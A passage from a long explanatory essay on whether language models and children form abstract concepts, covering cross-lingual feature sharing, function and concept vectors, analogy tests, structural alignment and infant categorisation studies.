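At the other extreme, Llama's 4–6% doesn't show that it has separate concepts for each language. Boguraev and colleagues found grammatical directions that worked across languages in the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. The two studies looked at different concepts, but the method may also explain some of the difference in their results. Llama wrote each solution separately, so points at the same distance from the end of two solutions could belong to different steps of the reasoning. Llama also solved the fewest problems, which left about 46,000 patterns per layer to train a dictionary of 12,288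 features, compared with more than 250,000 for either Qwen model. Phi, the other model with little sharing, had about 59,000. With so little data, a dictionary may not learn general features that occur in several languages.

All five models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use. The comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model suggests that sharing between languages could increase with model size.

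### Why would a model share features between languages?

One explanation is that sharing saves capacity, since a model then needs to represent *plural* only once for all its languages. According to *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), limited capacity forces models to find shared representations. The researchers tracked neurons through training and found that representations were language-specific at first and later became shared, as particular neurons came to respond to the same concept in several languages. The strict version of the shared-content account also predicts this order, but the order is no better evidence for that account here than in Bayazit and colleagues' study.

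If models shared concepts across languages mainly because they lacked space, smaller models should share more. Boguraev and colleagues expected this but found no overall effect of size, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that larger models share more. Economy could still explain the sharing if training favors reuse even when a model has plenty of capacity, as the penalty on large weights does in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Larger models may also be better at discovering what their languages have in common.

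Models might also learn to connect languages from texts that appear alongside their translations. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained models with different proportions of translated sentences and found that the proportion made very little difference to how well the languages aligned, even when it was zero. The translations did reduce the number of language-specific neurons, and they may have sped up sharing early in training. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes a stronger intervention, in which models read each document joined to its translation. These models became better at using information across languages, but their general language understanding didn't consistently improve. Translations can help, but models don't seem to need many of them.

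A third explanation is that languages have a common structure, partly because people use them to describe the same world. Words for dogs occur near words for barking in both French and English, so a model that has learned the connection in one language can use it to predict text in the other. The common structure includes grammar. Boguraev and colleagues found that their directions worked better between languages with similar grammars, and generally transferred best to and from the languages most similar to the rest. The amount of training text in a language mattered much less for two of the three constructions, but it was also a strong predictor for gender agreement, with a correlation of 0.72. All these correlations come from 13 languages at most.

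Similar grammar may not be the cause, because languages with similar grammars also tend to have related words and share word pieces. Word pieces can't be the whole explanation, since the directions also worked between languages with different scripts. Concepts like *small* would be more informative than the grammatical results about how much sharing comes from the world that languages describe. If these concepts come mainly from the world, they should transfer from English to Japanese about as well as from English to Dutch.

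Economy probably leads a network to share representations only when its tasks have structure in common. Johnston and Fusi's grid tasks have nothing in common, so reusing a representation saves nothing. Predicting French text and predicting Chinese text can be seen as two tasks that both depend on meaning. The looser version of the shared-content account fits language models better than the strict one, because the models retain information about how the tasks differ. Claude needs information about both the language and the meaning to choose a word, and Llama represents the language in every layer.

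## Do language models rely on their most abstract concepts when they solve a task?

A language model could have an abstract representation of a concept and still reach its answers without using it, just as a fluent speaker may know the rule for forming the past tense and never consult it in conversation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the features that represent the idea of opposites changed the answer in three languages, which suggests the model was using them, but that was one favourable example.

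Researchers have studied the question more broadly through *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually continue with "dirty". The prompt never mentions opposites, so something in the model's activity must indicate the task.

### A whole task in one vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a compact form of this information. For antonyms, their method works as follows:

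1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it completes correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts' examples, so that they no longer follow a rule.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Pick the heads that produce the largest rise across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for antonyms.

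The total is the *function vector* for antonyms. In GPT-J, a model with 448 attention heads, the researchers used only ten of them.

They then added function vectors to the model's activity while it processed a single word, with no examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the larger Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue *The word "x", means*, with a real word in place of x, it produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

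Todd and colleagues could also combine some vectors by arithmetic. They added the vector for copying the last item of a list to the one for naming the capital of the first country, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples to learn from. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms and translation.

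Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found something similar. They saved the vector of activity at the final arrow of a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new word and an arrow. The models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. In another test, the examples in the prompt called for the last item of a list, but the inserted vector came from prompts that called for the first item. The model's answers mostly matched the vector, giving the first item 78% of the time.

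A function vector that works in many kinds of prompt isn't necessarily the one the model forms in each of them, so it may not be the model's representation of a concept such as *antonym*. To find out, researchers have to extract vectors from different kinds of prompt and compare them.

### Heads that drive the answer and heads that track the concept

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) made this comparison for seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present and past tense, and singular and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each relation had 50 prompts of each type, for a total of 1,050. The paper tested four models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

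The researchers ranked every attention head in two ways. One ranking used activation patching to measure the head's effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues had done, but averaged over all the formats. The other used representational similarity analysis to measure the head's consistency, which was high if its outputs were more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two with different relations, whatever the prompts' formats. Adding up the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking gives a function vector, and adding up those in the second gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a *concept vector*.

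No head was in the top five of both rankings in any model. The last column below shows how many heads two random selections of 100 would share on average, which is 100 × 100 divided by the number of heads in the model.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
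| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that largely separate mechanisms drive the answer and represent the concept abstractly, which seems right for the highest-ranked heads. But these models have between 784 and 5,120 heads, so two unrelated rankings would also almost never share a top-five head. The overlap in the top 100 is three to seven times what chance would produce, which suggests that a head's effect on the answer is related to how abstractly it represents the concept.

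Function vectors and concept vectors also grouped differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type were very similar whatever the relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles if one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. They still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers didn't explain the grouping. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although they retained some information about the format.

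Patching within a single format might favour heads specific to that format, so as a control, Opiełka and colleagues saved activity from prompts in one format and patched it into shuffled prompts in another, for all six combinations of source and target. In each case, one to four of the five most influential heads were among the original top five for function vectors, and none was among the top five for concept vectors. The control is convincing for open-ended questions, where the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 12 to 41 percentage points. With multiple-choice questions as the target, no head raised it by more than about two points, so the test provides little evidence about what drives those answers.

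### The opposite of "salty"

To see what the two kinds of vector do, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as English antonyms and translations into French, and ended with a new word. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

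| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded French as well as the idea of an opposite. Answers in the multiple-choice prompts had the form "(a)", and the function vector from those prompts made the model output an opening bracket. The concept vector made the model more likely to output "sweet" in all three cases.

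Concept vectors from English questions also made Spanish antonyms more likely when the mixed prompts were in Spanish. It seems that the concept vector strengthened the antonym relation and the rest of the prompt determined the language.

Across the other relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when their format matched the new prompt, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors also did little unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. When Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to prompts without examples in their 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B reached 58% accuracy with the function vector and 2% with the concept vector. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, so the results show what a model can do with a strong signal, but not necessarily what it does with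 a normal one.

### "Next" in a shuffled alphabet

The 2025 study also found no stable pattern for *previous* and *next*. No head in Llama 3.1 70B scored above 0.16 for these two concepts, on a scale where 1 means that a head's activity matches the concepts perfectly. The best head for verbal concepts such as *antonym* and *category* scored 0.75. Still, the model correctly answered 98% of items such as "Monday → Tuesday" and 62% of items that asked which letter or word came before or after an asterisk in a row of symbols.

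Opiełka and colleagues suspected that the model relied on separate methods that would fail in an unfamiliar setting, and tested this with letter-string analogies. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ghi" should change to "ghj". Someone with a general concept of *next* can also solve such problems in a shuffled alphabet, as long as the prompt shows its order. The model's accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place, 5% with five and 0% with ten. Its activity on these problems also clustered separately from its activity on the other *next* tasks.

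This fits the idea that the model lacked a reusable concept of *next*, but there are other explanations. The study looked only for linear patterns, and each prompt contained a single worked example. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.4% of *next* problems in the normal alphabet after two examples, and all the *next* and *previous* problems after ten. So the 70B model's poor score with the normal alphabet may be due more to the prompt than to a missing concept, although Wessel did not test shuffled alphabets. The day after Monday and the letter to the right of an asterisk also may not be instances of one concept, in which case a good learner should represent them differently.

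Newer models do much better on scrambled alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. The steps went from one letter to its neighbour in half of the problems and skipped a letter in the other half.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% |
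| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in an earlier study got 51.5% of the harder problems right. Long and colleagues recount that critics once argued GPT-3 and GPT-4 lacked robust analogical reasoning, because those models did much worse when the alphabet's order was unfamiliar, while people did not. That argument no longer works for the best models.

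High accuracy doesn't show that GPT-5.4 has a stable internal representation of *next*, though, just as 98% on weekdays and similar lists didn't show it for Llama. A model that can reason at length before answering could instead look up each letter's position in the alphabet one step at a time. No one seems to have compared function vectors and concept vectors in models newer than 2024, and even function vectors may not work in them. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports a failed attempt to use function vectors to get Google's Gemma 3 to start tasks without examples.

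### Having the relation but not applying it

A model can also fail to use a concept it represents. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested three models on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts separately and couldn't give the answer without the first pair.

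The relation "author of" could be read from the model's activity more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong, so some failures came from not forming the relation. To test whether this explained every failure, the researchers replaced the first pair in failed analogies with a pair from successful ones. This changed the outcome in at most 38.4% of cases. In the remaining cases, copying activity between key positions in the prompt corrected up to 38.1% of the answers, apparently because the model had the relevant information but not in the place where it was needed. By contrast, according to Lee and colleagues, people may struggle to find a relation but can usually apply it once they have it.

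Llama 3.1 70B's concept vectors also often indicated the correct relation when its answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence that the model did not use the concept, because representing that a task calls for an antonym is not enough to produce the right word. A person who understood the task but had never learned the opposite of "posterior" would also fail.

### Are abstract concepts by-products?

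These results may mean that abstract concepts form during training but play little part in how a model performs tasks. The heads that represent them most consistently have little effect on the answer, and their vectors can barely get a model to start a task. Models also seem to have several ways of reaching the same answer. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models the same tasks through examples and through written instructions. Only four to seven of the 20 most influential heads were the same for both methods, depending on the model. But the shared heads behaved more alike in later layers, so the different ways of reaching an answer may partly converge.

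The other reading is that abstract concepts do affect the answer, but the method misses their effect because it patches one head at a time. If 50 heads each carry a small part of the concept, or if other heads can compensate when one changes, patching any single head will have little effect.

Evidence for this reading comes from a simpler task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B complete patterns of random words, such as "cup, dog, cup", after two examples of the same pattern. They selected attention heads by their causal effect and found three groups. Early heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, middle heads predict which role comes next, and late heads retrieve the word that fills it. Disabling any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to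 zero.

The middle heads' activity depended mostly on the role and only slightly on the particular words. These were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. So heads that drive the answer can be quite abstract. This is consistent with the 2026 results, because Yang and colleagues varied the words but not the format.

Wessel studied the same three groups in smaller models and found that their effects depend on one another. In Gemma 2 2B, Wessel patched activity from prompts with ten examples into prompts with none. Patching the middle heads alone raised the share of answers that followed the pattern from 1% to 31%, patching the late heads alone raised it to 17.5%, and patching both raised it to 56%. In prompts with one example, patching the early heads alone raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 19.5%. Yang and colleagues had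 found such heads indispensable in a larger model, so patching can make a necessary part of the mechanism look unimportant.

The near-right angles between function vectors are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part with length 3 and a relation part with length 1, all at right angles to one another, and that the relation part is exactly the same in every format. The cosine similarities are then

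different relations, same format: (3 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

same relation, different formats: (1 × 1) / (3² + 1²) = 0.1

This is close to what Opiełka and colleagues found, yet the step from *synonym* to *antonym* would be identical in every format, giving a parallelism score of 1. They could check for this by subtracting each format's average vector before comparing. A common part would also help explain why patching from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 23 points.

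The by-product reading therefore seems too strong, though no one has shown that it is wrong. If it is right, it is a serious problem for the looser version of the shared-content account, because a concept that the model bypasses saves no resources. The strict version could still be right about what the concept contains, but the model would not use that concept, like a child who has the concept *dangerous* and still needs a separate rule about cliffs.

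On the second reading, the results fit the looser version well. After a model has combined the shared variable, z, with whatever else matters for the task, we would expect to find a function vector that mixes *antonym* with *French* or *multiple-choice*.

### An experiment to separate the two readings

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors might detect the relation and pass it on to function vectors, which carry out the task. Alternatively, concept vectors might belong to a backup mechanism that normally has no effect.

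*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) reports a division of labour in Gemma 1 2B that resembles the first possibility. Some features detect that an example has just completed a task, and are active almost entirely on the examples' answers. Others help the model carry out the task, and are active mostly on the arrow before an answer. When the researchers removed the detecting features, the executing features became much less active for most tasks. They did not test whether the detecting features stay the same across formats, but the same method could be applied to concept vectors.

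Researchers could find the direction for *antonym* from open-ended questions in two languages and then remove it while the model answers multiple-choice questions. They would need to remove it from many heads at once and throughout the prompt, since the relation may act at the examples and not at the last token. They should leave the function-vector heads alone, because removing the direction there would damage the function vector directly. They could then extract the function vector and test whether it still makes the model produce antonyms in another prompt.

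| If the abstract concept is | Function vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A by-product | Still works | Unchanged |
| A cause spread over many heads | Stops working | Falls in every format |
| A backup | Still works | Falls only if the function-vector heads are also weakened |

Accuracy could also fall because the intervention damaged the model generally. Removing the direction for an unrelated concept would help rule this out. Replacing the *antonym* direction with the *synonym* direction would be a better test, because general damage might make the model give wrong answers but is unlikely to make it give synonyms.

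## How do children arrive at abstract concepts?

Hull tested the idea behind the shared-content account on college students, who already had plenty of concepts. Researchers can watch more of the process from the start in children. If children build abstract concepts from what specific categories share, comparing examples should help them, and they should learn specific concepts before general ones. The evidence is fairly good for the first prediction but much weaker for the second.

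### An apple, a pear and a balloon

Young children often rely on appearance when deciding what else a new word applies to. After hearing someone call an apple a "blicket", they may decide that a balloon is a blicket and a banana isn't. Gentner and Namy (1999), in *Comparison in the Development of Categories*, tested whether comparing examples would change this.

In one experiment, 16 four-year-olds learned the special names that a toy dog supposedly used for things. Half of the children saw one example of each category, such as an apple called a "blicket". The other half saw four, such as an apple, a pear, a slice of watermelon and a bunch of grapes, all called blickets. Every child then had to pick another blicket from two objects, such as a balloon and a banana. Children who had seen four examples chose the category member 84% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen one.

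The watermelon or the grapes might have looked more like a banana than the apple did. The second experiment, with 80 four-year-olds, therefore used only two examples, both of which adults had rated as looking more like the wrong answer than the right one. An apple and a pear each look more like a balloon than like a banana, so a child who went by appearance should have been at least as likely to choose the balloon after seeing both fruits as after seeing only one.

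| Choices of the category member | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| With a made-up name | 46% | 62% |
| Without a name ("the same kind of thing") | 41% | 50% |

Seeing two examples made children more likely to choose the banana, but the effect was modest. Even with two examples and a name, only 7 of 20 children did reliably better than guessing. The name seemed to help, but the data were too noisy to show that comparison works better with a name than without one.

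Namy, Gentner and Clepper found in *How Close Is Too Close?* that four-year-olds kept choosing by appearance even after comparing two examples, if the examples were nearly identical. But many later studies have confirmed the general finding that children who compare examples rely less on appearance and more on kind when they extend a new name, according to *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* (2025).

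Gentner and Namy reject the simple form of the shared-content account, although this result appears to support the account. A child who kept only the features the apple and the pear share would keep "round", which fits the balloon. The children instead seem to have noticed something less visible, such as that people eat both. A defender of the account could reply that being edible is also a shared property, but would then have to explain why comparison brings out edibility rather than roundness.

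### How structural alignment works

Gentner and Namy's explanation is *structural alignment*, matching the parts and relations of two examples so that what they share stands out. *Two Forces in the Development of Relational Similarity* (Gentner, Rattermann and colleagues, 1995) describes a computer model of this process. The model's inputs are descriptions of objects, their attributes (such as *red*), relations between objects (such as *tows*) and relations between relations (such as *causes*).

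Suppose a truck tows a car that has broken down, and in another scene a similar car tows a boat that has broken down:

causes(broken(car), tows(truck, car))

causes(broken(boat), tows(car, boat))

The model compares them as follows.

1. It matches everything that is identical in the two descriptions. "Tows" matches "tows", and the two cars match because both are, say, small, red and old. Some of these matches conflict.
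2. It enforces consistency. Each object can have only one partner, and if two relations match, the things they connect must match too. If "tows" matches "tows", the truck has to go with the second car, and the first car with the boat.
3. It combines consistent matches into larger interpretations. Here one interpretation pairs the two cars, and the other pairs objects that have the same role.
4. It scores each interpretation. Every match earns points and passes some of them down to the things it connects.

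The last step favours connected relations over isolated attributes. Suppose each matching attribute or relation earns 1 point and passes half of its total to each thing it connects. Pairing the cars gives three matching attributes, which earn 3 points and pass 1.5 to the pair of cars, for a total of 4.5. Pairing by role also gives three matches ("causes", "broken" and "tows"), but "causes" passes points to the other two, which pass points to the objects:

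1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 6.25

So the first car is matched with the boat. If the cars shared five attributes instead of three, their pair would score 7.5, and the first car would be matched with the other car based on appearance.

People's choices show both effects. When asked which object in the other scene corresponded to a car being towed, most adults picked the similar car. Adults who had first rated how similar the two scenes were tended to pick the boat instead. Children find roles harder to match when the objects are more distinctive. In one game that Gentner and colleagues describe, an experimenter and a child each had three objects arranged by size. The child's sticker was always under the object in the same position as the one hiding the experimenter's sticker. Some objects appeared in both rows but in different positions. Three-year-olds found their sticker on the first try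 54% of the time with plain pots and boxes, but 32% of the time with colourful toys.

Structural alignment partly answers Cassirer's complaint about cherries and meat. Both are red and juicy, but these are isolated matches, so they would count for less than a connected set, such as a seed that grows into a plant that produces more seeds. The answer is only partial because the model's designers have already divided the descriptions it receives into attributes and relations, whereas a child also has to work out that division.

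Aligning two things also makes their differences easier to see. *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle* (2025) recounts an experiment in which people named either something that pairs of concepts had in common, such as that trees and children both grow, or an association between them, such as that children climb trees. Later they listed differences for as many pairs as they could, choosing from old and new ones. Those who had looked for common properties found more differences for the old pairs than for the new ones, which would have been harder if they had kept only what the concepts had in common.

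### Easy comparisons first

Two things can share a pattern that comparing their existing descriptions would not reveal. For example, a row of circles that get bigger and a row of squares that get darker both show a steady increase, but "bigger than" and "darker than" are different relations. Kotovsky and Gentner (1996), in *Comparison and Categorization in the Development of Relational Similarity*, asked children which of two rows was more like a third. Both choices contained the same objects, but only one had them in the matching pattern. Gentner and colleagues give the results for 12 children of each age when the changes ran in the same direction. Children who guessed would be right 50% of the time on average.

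| Age | Both rows vary in size, or both in darkness | One varies in size, the other in darkness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 49% |
| 6 | 90% | 75% |
| 8 | 96% | 90% |

One eight-year-old, after struggling with several of the harder problems, announced, "It's exactly the same, but different!" and got all the rest right.

The four-year-olds in the table did easy and hard problems in a mixed order. Another group did eight easy problems first and then got 60% of the hard ones right, only marginally better than chance. The improvement was concentrated in the five children who had done well on the easy problems. They got 80% of the hard ones right, compared with 48% for children who had done equally well on the easy problems in the mixed order. This result is less reliable because the group was very small and was chosen by score.

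Practice alone does not explain the gain. *Modeling Learning via Progressive Alignment using Interim Generalizations* (Kandaswamy, Forbus and Gentner) describes a control group whose easy problems involved only size, and who did worse on the hard problems than children who had practised with both size and darkness. *Judgments of Relational Similarity by 4-year-olds* (Hoshino) reports a partial replication, which found the benefit with geometric figures but not with animations.

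Gentner and colleagues suspect that easy comparisons lead children to describe the rows differently:

darker(A, B) → greater(darkness(A), darkness(B))

bigger(C, D) → greater(size(C), size(D))

Before the change, the two relations share nothing that the child could keep, but afterwards they share "greater". Kandaswamy and colleagues built a model that makes this change when neither of two answers fits better. It solved all the hard problems after easy ones involving both size and darkness, but only half of them after problems involving size alone. Because the programmers had built in this way of redescribing relations, the model shows that the change would be enough, but not how children come to make it.

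Words can have a similar effect. In the sticker game, Gentner and colleagues taught three-year-olds to call the large, medium and small objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby". Accuracy rose from 54% to 89% with plain objects and from 32% to 79% with colourful ones. Made-up words such as "jiggy" and "fantan" didn't help. The familiar words seem to have worked because children already knew the pattern from families. Goddu (2019) describes a related effect, in which three-year-olds find a prize on the correct shelf much more easily when matching shelves have the same name. So language can help a child notice a relation even when it doesn't supply the concept.

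### The fortress and the tumour

None of these experiments had children compare categories that call for different actions, as the rules about danger do. Research on adults comes closer. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a doctor with a ray that can destroy a patient's tumour. A strong ray would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak one would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads, because a whole army would set off the mines on any single road.

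According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10% of people solved the puzzle unaided and 30% after reading the story. With a hint to use the story, 75–92% solved it. Most people could therefore apply the general's strategy to the tumour, but few thought of doing so without the hint.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried to get people to extract the principle from a single story by having them summarise it, or by giving them a statement of the principle or a diagram. None of this helped much. People did better when they read two stories with the same kind of solution and described how the stories were alike. The statements and diagrams also became useful once people had two stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that people's descriptions of the similarities fell into three levels of quality, depending on how much of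 the principle they included, and that people with better descriptions were more likely to solve the puzzle, with or without a hint.

This is good evidence that people can form an abstract idea from two situations whose right actions have little in common on the surface. The link with the quality of the descriptions is weaker evidence, since people who write good descriptions may just be better at solving problems. People who have formed the idea also may not use it. Catrambone and Holyoak point out that people in most such studies attempted the new problem immediately after the stories. A six-minute gap and a change of setting can remove the benefit.

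### What names have in common

A child can also compare whole categories. By the age of two or three, many children extend the name of a new solid object to things of the same shape, even if their colour and material differ. Children may learn this *shape bias* from the names they already know. Most balls are round and most spoons have a similar shape, so a child who knows enough such words could work out that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape.

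Linda Smith and colleagues tested this in 2002 with 17-month-olds, who were too young to have a reliable shape bias. Once a week for seven weeks, the children played with objects from four made-up categories while an experimenter named them. Each category had two objects of the same shape but different colours and materials. When the children then saw new objects with new names, they applied each name to other objects of the same shape, while children of the same age without the training did not. The trained children's parents also reported that they were learning names for everyday objects faster.

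| | First category | Second category | What the categories have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | All shape A | All shape B | Members have the same shape |
| Colour | Varies | Varies | Members differ in colour |
| Material | Varies | Varies | Members differ in material |

The two categories are alike in how they are organised, but their objects have no shape in common, so comparing objects across categories would teach the child nothing useful. A child who has learned how the categories are organised needs only one example to guess what a new name applies to, so one generalisation speeds up the next.

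Of the studies with children, this one comes closest to the shared-content account, because the abstract knowledge comes from several categories and goes beyond all of them. But the study was small, and the categories all served the same purpose, naming. It also shows only that the shape bias can develop this way, not that it does so outside the laboratory.

The bias may also help children learn about less visible properties. In an earlier study that Gentner and Namy describe, children learned a name for an apple and then chose another example from a pear, a balloon, a banana and a tree. About 80% chose the balloon or the pear, which are shaped like the apple. When they had to choose again, those who had picked the pear tended to pick the banana, although the balloon was still available. Comparing the apple with the pear may have drawn their attention to what fruits have in common. Or perhaps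 the children who picked the pear already knew more about fruit.

### Do infants start with general categories?

In the 1990s, Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough reported that infants form broad categories before specific ones, contrary to the strict version of the account. They let infants aged 7 to 11 months handle a series of small models from one category, then a model from another. Infants who have noticed a category usually examine the new model for longer. Those aged 9 and 11 months did so when an aeroplane followed a series of birds, even though all the models had outstretched wings, but not when a fish followed a series of dogs. In another experiment, 14-month-olds who had watched someone give a toy dog a drink then gave drinks to other animals, but rarely to vehicles.

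The simple network that learned about living things also learned *animal* before *canary*, but other studies of infants have found the reverse order. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* cites experiments in which infants of 4 to 10 months distinguished pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, while the distinction between animate and inanimate things appeared only between 10 and 19 months. An infant could separate cats from dogs by small differences in their faces without having a concept of either. The same objection applies to Mandler and McDonough's results, because some of the many visible differences between animals and vehicles might remain even between birds and aeroplanes. The order in which infants show these distinctions seems to depend on what the test requires.

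In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants instead of relying on behaviour. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, trees, towels and shopping trolleys. The researchers scanned 130 infants at about two months and 65 at about nine months (the main text gives 65, the methods section 66). After removing scans with too much movement, they analysed data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months, along with 17 adults. An earlier conference paper on the same study, *Deep Neural Network Models of Infant Visual Cortex* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2024), used data from 103 and 38 infants.

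The researchers used representational similarity analysis to test whether brain activity was more alike for pictures from the same group. They corrected for size, colour and two simple measures of shape. The table gives the correlations for the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects.

| Division of the pictures | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
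|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large or small inanimate objects | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

At two months, activity in this region already distinguished animate from inanimate things, but it distinguished narrower categories such as *cat* about equally well. So the study doesn't show that either kind came first. It does suggest that if infants derive broad categories from specific ones, they do so within weeks of birth rather than after months of learning.

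"Animate" may also overstate what the brain represents. At every age, activity for a rubber duck resembled activity for animals. Four simple visual measures can't capture everything that makes a thing look like an animal, and infants could represent that look without knowing anything about being alive. Nature Asia's *Infants can visually categorize objects at two months* (2026) goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The infants only had to look at pictures, and although researchers could read the categories from their brain activity, nobody tested whether the infants could use them.

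O'Doherty and colleagues then gave the same 36 pictures to three versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. One had random weights, one had learned from labelled photographs, and one had learned from photographs without labels. The trained networks matched infants' brain activity better than the random one did, even for two-month-olds, and activity in the ventral region was most like that in the networks' deeper layers. According to the conference paper, this surprised the researchers, who had expected a network at an earlier stage of training to fit better because infants had seen tens of thousands of times fewer images than the networks.

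The comparison shows that a learner could get features like the infants' from visual experience alone, without names for things, but not whether infants got them that way. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of blurry vision are enough or whether the brain is partly prepared for such categories at birth. They also found almost no consistent pattern of activity at two months in the neighbouring lateral occipital cortex, which is usually considered an earlier stage of processing. Infants apparently do not have to complete each stage before the next starts to work.

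In scalp recordings, responses to categories appear later. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* followed 45 infants who saw a rapid stream of pictures, with one category appearing at regular intervals. There were no reliable responses at 3 to 4 months. Reliable responses to faces appeared at 4 to 6 months, and to limbs and places at around 6 to 8 months. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because they used different categories and very different methods, and scalp electrodes can miss fine patterns that a scanner detects. Still, the difference makes it risky to fix an age from either study.

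### Learning "same" and then missing it

Infants can also learn relations such as *same* and *different*, which do not depend on what the objects look like. Ferry, Hespos and Gentner (2015) could not replicate an earlier finding that infants learn the relation from a single pair of objects. But infants of 7 and 9 months who saw four distinct pairs generalised the relation to new pairs, which fits the idea that comparing examples helps. Monkeys have needed more than 4,700 trials to learn a similar distinction.

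In 2016, Caren Walker, Sophie Bridgers and Alison Gopnik tested whether young children could learn the relations "same" and "different". Some children saw a toy play music when an experimenter put two identical blocks on it, and others saw it play when the two blocks were different. Each child then had to choose a new pair of blocks to make it play. American toddlers aged 18 to 30 months usually chose the correct pair, but older children, aged 36 to 48 months, did no better than chance.

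Three-year-olds also fail when there is no toy. Christie and Gentner (2014) showed 50 preschoolers a card with two identical shapes and asked whether it was more like a card with a new identical pair or one with two different shapes. Only the oldest group, aged about four and a half, did better than chance. In *Symmetry*, Shao and Gentner (2019) found that children did not reliably succeed at a similar task involving symmetry until age eight or nine, unless the cards encouraged useful comparisons.

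It seems unlikely that three-year-olds lose the concept. Walker and colleagues suggested that these children had learned to expect individual objects to cause things, and found that they did better when asked to explain what they saw. Four-year-olds can also start to pass the card task after eight practice trials at matching by number or size, none of which involves *same* or *different*. Eight trials would hardly be enough to teach them a new concept, but could change what they look for.

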